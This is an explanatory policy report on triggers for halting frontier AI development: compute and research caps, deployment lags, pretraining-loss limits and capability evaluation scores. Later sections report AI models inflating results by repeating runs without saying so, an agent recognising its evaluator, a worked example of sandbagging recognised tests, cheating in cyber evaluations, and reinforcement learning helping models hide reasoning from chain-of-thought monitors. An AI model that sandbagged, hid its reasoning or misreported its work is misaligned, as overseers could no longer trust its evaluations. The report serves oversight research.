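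Al Ramiah and colleagues would account for rising efficiency by having an expert panel lower the threshold when a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They reject such tests as the trigger itself because tests can miss unknown dangers, but think the tests are good enough for adjusting a compute limit that has a large safety margin. The EU can already make such changes quickly, since the Commission can update its threshold without a full vote in the European Parliament. But a panel can only respond to efficiency gains it knows about, and companies often keep theirs secret. A revised threshold would also miss the capability a model gains from extra compute when it is used.

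### Capping research instead of runs

Many of these gaps arise because the count applies to a single model. A limit on all the compute a developer uses to improve its models would also cover failed runs, synthetic data and efficiency experiments, and the developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a run. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a limit, set as a percentage of the developer's total compute, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (pacing-ai.com).

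One proposal would have each company log all its computing work in chip-hours, along with who started each job, the type of chip and the data used. The company would convert the total into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify the work using both AI and human reviewers. "Capabilities" work would include training, experiments, data generation and any internal use of models for these purposes. The company would then publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the proposal's illustrative example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute without a cap and 20 percent with one, and most of the difference goes to customers.

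If compute is counted in chip-hours, the auditor doesn't have to estimate utilisation, but a company could get more research out of its allowance by using its chips more efficiently.

A company using 100,000 H100 chips for a single training run at 40 percent utilisation could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If a cap limited capabilities research to 15 percent of the company's compute, the same run would take 195 days and leave no room under the cap for other capabilities research. The cap would slow research but not halt it unless the permitted share were zero. It could still be part of a conditional commitment. The think tank IFP describes an if-then version in which companies would shift resources away from automated AI research once models passed a threshold.

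Alaga and Schuett saw a danger that pauses could lead to a sudden leap once large runs resume, and this is the basis of the argument for capping research as well as training. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang" and adds that other countries could steal them in the meantime. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument in a comment on Davidmanheim's post about OpenAI's proposed limits, and prefers compute caps to any limit on the models a developer may train.

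How much a cap would slow research depends on how much research needs compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour stays the same and research compute falls from 66 to 20 percent of the total, progress falls to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 percent, of its former speed. The real slowdown could be greater because AI systems, which also need compute, now do part of the labour.

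Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, where Dean, Larsen and Lifland work, include larger effects. In a post with the same title as the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI systems rapidly speeds itself up. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. These figures come from a speculative model built by people who want a slowdown, so the contrast between them is more informative than either number. It suggests that a trigger that stops only pretraining would achieve little, even if it worked perfectly.

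### Deployment lags

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define a deployment lag of X months as a rule that a company may use only models at least X months old, or models no more capable than those, for AI research. A freeze instead bars the company from using models above a fixed capability level for AI research. They rate compute caps as similar to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over time.

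The AI Futures Project has suggested a lag of about nine months. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a shorter one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve future ones. He has committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout.

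A lag sets a precise length of time, but it needs a start date. A developer that keeps training a model in small steps could dispute which version is new or when a gain becomes significant. The auditor also has to decide whether a model is helping with AI research, much as a cap requires deciding which work counts as capabilities research.

### Objections to caps

One objection is that important research may not need much compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half of the innovations would have been possible even under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. But he also found that among innovations that used significant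 resources, compute requirements were doubling each year. A cap on a company's total compute also limits how many ideas it can test, including failed ones, which a list of successful innovations leaves out.

Another objection is that companies could make AI safer without slowing it down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, without cutting capabilities research. If development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the model limits how long the regulator can delay any capability, and assumes that more compute for safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger. If safety researchers mainly need more time, the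 case for a cap is stronger than his results suggest.

Unlike a fixed limit on compute, a percentage cap also lets a company triple its research by tripling its chips. The AI Futures Project raises the further problem that a constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when a slowdown matters least. Regulators could lower the percentage as capabilities rise, but they would then need a capability trigger as well. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead proposes a hard cap on research compute combined with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap.

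Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could abuse the boundary between capabilities research and other work. They classify anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Companies would have to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 of their other projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each uses. If 5 percent of the compute reported as going to other work actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one such project. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the company's own description. For safety research, the AI Futures Project prefers to make companies publish their code and results, so that any advance in capabilities would also help their competitors.

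Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than its allowance.

Companies could also move work out of auditors' sight, for example by having an outside firm generate their training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Lifland expects that companies could evade almost any of these rules by doing prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Deployment lags have the same weakness, since a company could run its newest model on hidden chips. Auditors would thus have to account for all of a company's compute under either rule.

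## Pretraining loss as a trigger

A limit on pretraining loss would catch many of the efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because it applies regardless of how much compute training used. Those gains are already large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, those models would fall below California's threshold.

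Pachocki proposed common limits on 22 November 2026. The first limit would be based on log-perplexity "and other measurements", and further limits would follow. The passage that Davidmanheim reproduces gives an example of a milestone that would let developers go beyond the first limit: a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect.

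In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower pretraining loss makes a model better at reasoning without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads the written steps then sees less of the reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this and asks all frontier developers to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning improves as loss falls. With such data, developers could set the loss limit at the point where existing monitors stop being good enough.

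### What the number means

To measure log-perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it hasn't seen in training and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity L is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609) / 3, or about 0.80.

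Perplexity is e^L. It is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each step, as DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) explains. A perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Unlike most capability thresholds, a loss limit would leave little to interpret once developers had agreed on the test. A verifier could also apply it before training ends. Loss starts high and falls during training, so the verifier could test saved versions of the model and stop the run when one reached the limit.

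### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss figures OpenAI has published start with GPT-3.5 and are measured on a fixed test set of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
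| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. This favors using loss as a trigger, since a capability test can only detect what its designers thought to look for. The same uncertainty makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would rest on an extrapolation from OpenAI's own models, not on any known danger at that value.

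### How fast the loss is falling

How soon a limit would matter depends on the rate of progress, which seems to have changed abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures for 13 models, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

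At the earlier rate of 0.022 per year, loss would take about 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the recent rate of 0.156 per year, it would take about 4.6 months, and reaching 0.68 would take about 6.2 months. That would leave developers very little time to agree on a limit, let alone build a successor to today's monitors. Some of that time may already have passed, because OpenAI has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

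There are good reasons not to rely on the recent rate. METR left the unreleased model out of its fit, the steep line covers only about nine months, and METR said it would need more data to interpret the break. In a follow-up note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers tried to explain why two indices of AI capability show no such break. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but they present this as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

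A loss trigger is less reliable because changes in pretraining loss have not matched changes in measured capability. Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster around April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing, and its trend did not change again when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. A verifier who watched only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and might have overestimated capability gains in 2026.

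The early trend is also less steady than its slope suggests. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A sudden drop followed by a long plateau therefore describes the period better than a slow decline.

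This pattern supports an explanation that gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have included. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and had plenty of unused compute to train on. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but if it did, the steep fall is partly a catch-up that will slow down, and 4.6 months is too short an estimate. Even a temporary catch-up could carry a model past a limit, so a developer shouldn't set the limit on the assumption that the slow rate will return.

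Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fitted 5 percent more text into each token, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 in the old unit, and the plateau after GPT-4 would hide real progress.

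### Why developers' figures can't be compared yet

The tokenizer problem is worse when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token then contains less text and is easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better. If both companies had the same limit on loss per token, Anthropic would have to stop first.

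The remedy is to measure loss per byte of text. With b bytes per token on average, the conversion is:

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

A model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token and 4 bytes per token has 0.76 / (4 × 0.693), or about 0.27 bits per byte. A model with 3 bytes per token has the same bits per byte if its loss is 0.57 nats per token. The two models predict text equally well, but a limit of 0.70 nats per token would already have stopped the second model and not the first.

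Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly responded to this kind of criticism by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is not hard, but Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should have made the adjustment itself.

Converting the unit still leaves the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code. One company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than the other's. No conversion factor can correct for that unless both companies run the same model on both test sets. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, therefore says only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Even the slopes depend on the tokenizer, since a fall of 0.156 a year at 4 bytes per token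 would be 0.117 at 3 bytes.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the most serious being that it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models, which Faisal reports, show this. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

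| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. The frontier gains about 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index, so if the two indexes have the same scale, the gap equals about 16 months of progress. Anthropic's own models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

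A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound". A model whose loss falls below a very low limit is probably capable, but one that stays above it could still be dangerous after enough reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes him. OpenAI's monitoring study gives this some support. It found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, which could let a model hide its reasoning from a monitor. A loss limit meant to protect monitoring could therefore weaken it by pushing developers toward reinforcement learning. Kaplan describes his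 evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of their underlying pretrained models in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear function that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Improvements other than lower loss therefore continued at about 52 percent of the full rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

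If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. The developers of the models in his sample were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would have moved staff and compute to other methods, so the slowdown would be smaller than he estimates. He argues that halving the rate is better than nothing and might be the right amount. But it would not be a halt, because after two years at the limit the best models would still have gained about 14 points, slightly more than the open-weight frontier now gains in one year.

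### Raising the loss on purpose

Under a limit, developers would want a high loss instead of the usual low one. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that it is surely easy to raise it while barely harming the capabilities that matter. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it can still be as capable as its developer likes.

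A less obvious way for a developer to raise the measured loss is to make the model put, say, 6 percent of the probability at every step on meaningless tokens. This multiplies the probability of each correct token by 0.94 and adds −ln 0.94, or about 0.06, to the loss, so a model whose true loss is 0.70 would score 0.76. The developer could then recover the model's full ability by filtering out the meaningless tokens when using it.

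The timing of the loss reading also matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, which makes the loss drop quickly. A company could try to avoid the trigger by taking the official reading just before this stage, or by calling the last part of pretraining something else.

Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agreed that sabotaging it on a known dataset would be trivial. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from trying, according to The Rupture Brief. Davidmanheim's point is persuasive if the test text is secret and varied. To raise a model's loss on unknown text, a developer has to make the model worse at predicting text in general, or add a distortion like the one above that a verifier can look for in the model's probabilities. The verifier could also fine-tune the model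 briefly on similar text. If the loss fell much further than it did for comparable models, the developer had probably inflated it.

### What a checkable limit would need

OpenAI chose the test set, ran the test and published the result, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. A verifier would need a common test set that no developer has seen. Keeping it secret makes deliberate distortion harder and prevents false alarms, since a model that has memorised the test text will have a misleadingly low loss.

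A verifier could build a test set as Ivanov did, using only text from after the models' training data ended. He tried three mixes of web pages, code and other material, and all three gave much the same result, although individual datasets agreed less well. This weakens Ord's further objection that OpenAI's reliance on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers train them more heavily on code. But developers will eventually train on newer text, so the verifier would have to replace the set regularly. It could convert the limit from the old set to the new one by running the same few reference models on both.

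The test set also has to be large enough. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens are independent, a test of 100,000 tokens has a margin of error of about ±0.009, nearly half the width of Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 window. With 10 million tokens, the margin falls to about ±0.001. Real tokens in the same document are not independent, so the verifier would need more tokens. Even so, the verifier can calculate this error in advance, which it can't do for the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks.

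The agreement would have to state the limit in bits per byte and specify which version of the model counts. The verifier would then test the pretrained model before reinforcement learning changes its predictions, and check a hash to confirm that the developer goes on to use the same model. The test should run where the developer cannot copy the test text. Neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Altman and Greg Brockman provides for such outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan proposes evaluators who work inside the companies.

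Because loss falls as models improve, the limit has to be higher than the loss at which harm becomes possible. Suppose harm becomes possible at 0.70 and loss falls by 0.001 a day late in a run. If readings are a week apart and can be too high by 0.01, and stopping takes a day, the limit would have to be at least 0.70 + 0.001 × 8 + 0.01 = 0.718. The extra 0.018 equals about six weeks of progress at the recent rate.

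A limit on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning, so the agreement would need a second measure. A compute cap could limit the amount of reinforcement learning but would not measure how much it improves the model. Kaplan would instead track a general capability score after all training, along with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Either the loss limit or one of these measures could trigger the halt, so a developer could not avoid it by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

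## Capability evaluation scores as a trigger

Evaluators can test a model after reinforcement learning, so a capability score includes gains that a limit on pretraining loss would miss. The score can also relate more directly than compute or loss to the harms people fear. But turning a harm into a score requires a series of choices, and each one can change the score enough to start or prevent a halt.

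### From a feared harm to a cut-off

The evaluator starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause what harm with an AI model, and how. In one approach, the evaluator names an intolerable outcome, writes scenarios that would lead to it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of them. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an outcome-based threshold.

The evaluator then needs tasks that stand in for the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Elicitation involves deciding which tools the model gets, how much compute it may use on each attempt, and whether its safeguards are on. The evaluator also has to choose a scoring rule, such as counting only complete break-ins or giving credit for each step.

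The cut-off, the score at which the trigger fires, should depend on the threat model. If an attacker can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, a model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts gives the attacker about a 65 percent chance of success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A cut-off of 50 percent would then be much too high.

Finally, the cut-off needs a safety margin for progress between tests. Calculating that margin requires a growth rate, and AISI's estimates for cyber tasks come closest to providing one. AISI measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

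Suppose harm becomes possible when a model can complete 40-hour tasks, tests are three months apart, and it takes a month to run a test and stop training. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows 1.8-fold in those four months, so the trigger has to fire at about 22 hours. An evaluator who relied on the older estimate would set it at 28 hours, and the model could reach 51 hours before training stopped. Even the newer estimate may understate growth, since later models AISI tested exceeded its previous trends.

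### Ruling a capability out or showing that it is present

If a model fails tasks that are easier than causing the feared harm, that can help rule out the capability, but passing them proves little. To show that the capability is present, the tasks must be about as hard as causing the harm. Failing these harder tasks doesn't prove that a model is safe, because an attacker may find an easier target or a better way to use the model.

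A commitment therefore has to specify whether training stops when the evaluator can no longer rule out the capability, or only when a test has shown it. OpenAI used both standards for Astra. In August it could not rule out Critical capability, and in September it concluded that the model had it.

The difference matters even for a single test, because scores have a margin of error. Suppose a model passes 22 of 50 tasks, or 44 percent, and the cut-off is 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

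p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. Here it runs from about 30 to 58 percent. The model scored below the line, but the test can't show that its true pass rate is below it. If the pass rate stayed at 44 percent, the evaluator would need about 263 tasks to bring the top of the interval under 50 percent.

With 50 tasks, the evaluator can show that the model's true pass rate is below 50 percent only if it passes 18 or fewer, and that the rate is above 50 percent only if it passes 32 or more. The table compares three possible rules by the approximate chance of a needless halt for a model whose true rate is 44 percent and of a missed halt for one whose true rate is 55 percent.

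| Training stops | Passes needed, out of 50 | Needless halt | Missed halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the test rules the capability out | 19 | 84 percent | Under 1 percent |
| If the score reaches the cut-off | 25 | 24 percent | 20 percent |
| Only if the test shows the capability | 32 | Under 1 percent | 87 percent |

More tasks would reduce both errors, but only if the tasks are reasonably independent, because an evaluator learns little more from fifty variations on the same problem than from one.

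### The UK's cyber ranges

AISI's results from 2026 show how quickly a model can cross a cut-off. In April, AISI reported on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. The run counts, times and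 costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

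Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and the network was smaller than a typical company's. A setup error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, although neither model obtained login credentials that way. On the other hand, the range had no internet connection, which may have made the task harder. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can break into a hardened network that nobody is actively defending, but weaker evidence about how they would do against a defended one.

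The number of runs was small, but this hardly matters for the Astra models because their results were so one-sided. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is at least 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. Failures are harder to interpret, since even ten in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent.

### Why a pass-or-fail test gives little warning

If a company had promised to halt when a model solved Zero Energy in half of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, would not have triggered the halt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, would have far exceeded that threshold. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

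Long tasks with pass-or-fail scoring tend to produce such jumps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability p, its chance of completing them all is p³², assuming that the steps are independent and the model can't recover from a failure.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3 percent |
| 95 percent | 19 percent |
| 98 percent | 52 percent |
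| 99.9 percent | 97 percent |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90 to 98 percent gets only slightly better at each step of a long task, but it goes from nearly always failing the whole task to completing it about half the time. A trigger meant to give warning should therefore count completed steps or use tasks of graded difficulty.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test suite of this kind, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges, 15 percent of the Medium ones and 17 percent of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent. Neither solved any at the highest level, Elite, so the suite can still measure further progress. Progress between the two models was fast here too, but Sol already solved enough that a trigger set at 10 percent of the Hard challenges would have fired for it, one model before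 the jump on Zero Energy.

More frequent tests would also help. The developer could test versions saved during training, when a model presumably passes through the intermediate scores that a comparison of finished models misses. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost, 12 runs of Zero Energy cost about $5,000 in model usage, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Time is the larger obstacle, because a two-day test delays any halt by two days unless training pauses until the result is in.

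### How far elicitation moves a score

A 24-hour time limit would have put GPT-6 Astra below a 50 percent cut-off. Its median solve took 42.6 hours, so at least six of its eleven successful runs would have failed, and its score would have dropped from 100 percent to 45 percent or less. More generally, AISI reports that standard evaluations cap how much compute an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the frontier seems to advance.

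The effect on broad indices appears smaller. OpenAI sells Pro versions of some models, which use more compute on each answer. In five pairs that Epoch AI lists, from o3 to GPT-5.5, the Pro version scores between 0.3 and 3 points higher on Epoch's capability index. Three points is two to three months of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

The index also has a margin of error. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, with a 90 percent interval from 158.7 to 164.4. That 5.7-point range equals four to five months of progress, so a developer could spend most of the time it takes to train the next model disputing whether a trigger based on this index had been met.

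Scores also depend on which checkpoint (saved version of a model) the evaluators test. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time. Better evidence is that the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

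A commitment should specify the budget for each attempt, based on the resources the feared attacker could have. It should also require the evaluator to report scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not ruled out the capability.

### Models that recognise a test or cheat on it

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent running in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. This was one deployment, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and identifying the institute doesn't mean that the agent lowered its performance. But it shows that evaluators can't assume a model is unaware of the test.

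Suppose a model can pass 60 percent of the tasks, recognises half of them as tests, and deliberately fails half of the recognised tasks that it could have passed. Its score falls to 60 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 45 percent, which is below a 50 percent cut-off. Adding more tasks would narrow the score's margin of error without correcting the underestimate.

Cheating can also raise a score. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets credit without doing the task as intended may cause a false alarm, although the cheating may itself be a sign of dangerous ability. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of what the model did as well as the scores. If a score is used as a trigger, they should agree in advance how to count runs in which the model cheated.

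### AI research ability

Automated AI research is the hardest capability to score. Good research may take months and experts may disagree about its value, whereas a computer break-in has a clear end point. Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids part of this problem by testing whether a model can match a human invention it has never seen.

Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong, recent technique developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

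Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the task's scope. After Epoch AI adjusted for both, the figure was 15 percent. A trigger set at 25 percent would therefore have fired on Sol's first score but not on the adjusted one.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A verifier would have to check the experiments as well as the write-ups, which makes this kind of evaluation slow and expensive.

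The test also needs a new human invention for each generation of models, one too recent to be in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it based its method on a partial copy of SDPO. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another approach, which uses unpublished papers. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two such papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Using unpublished papers avoids memorised answers, but two papers are far too few for a reliable score.

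General benchmark scores are not a good substitute. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes such gaps partly to the choice of easily graded tasks for benchmarks and to developers training models for the benchmarks.

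A trigger could instead be based on whether AI is speeding up research at the company, as one of Anthropic's thresholds is. METR tried to measure this over 11 weeks at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staffing and compute figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which lies within that range, so the measurement has the same problem as the model with 22 passes out of 50.

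People can therefore reach different verdicts from the same public evidence. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

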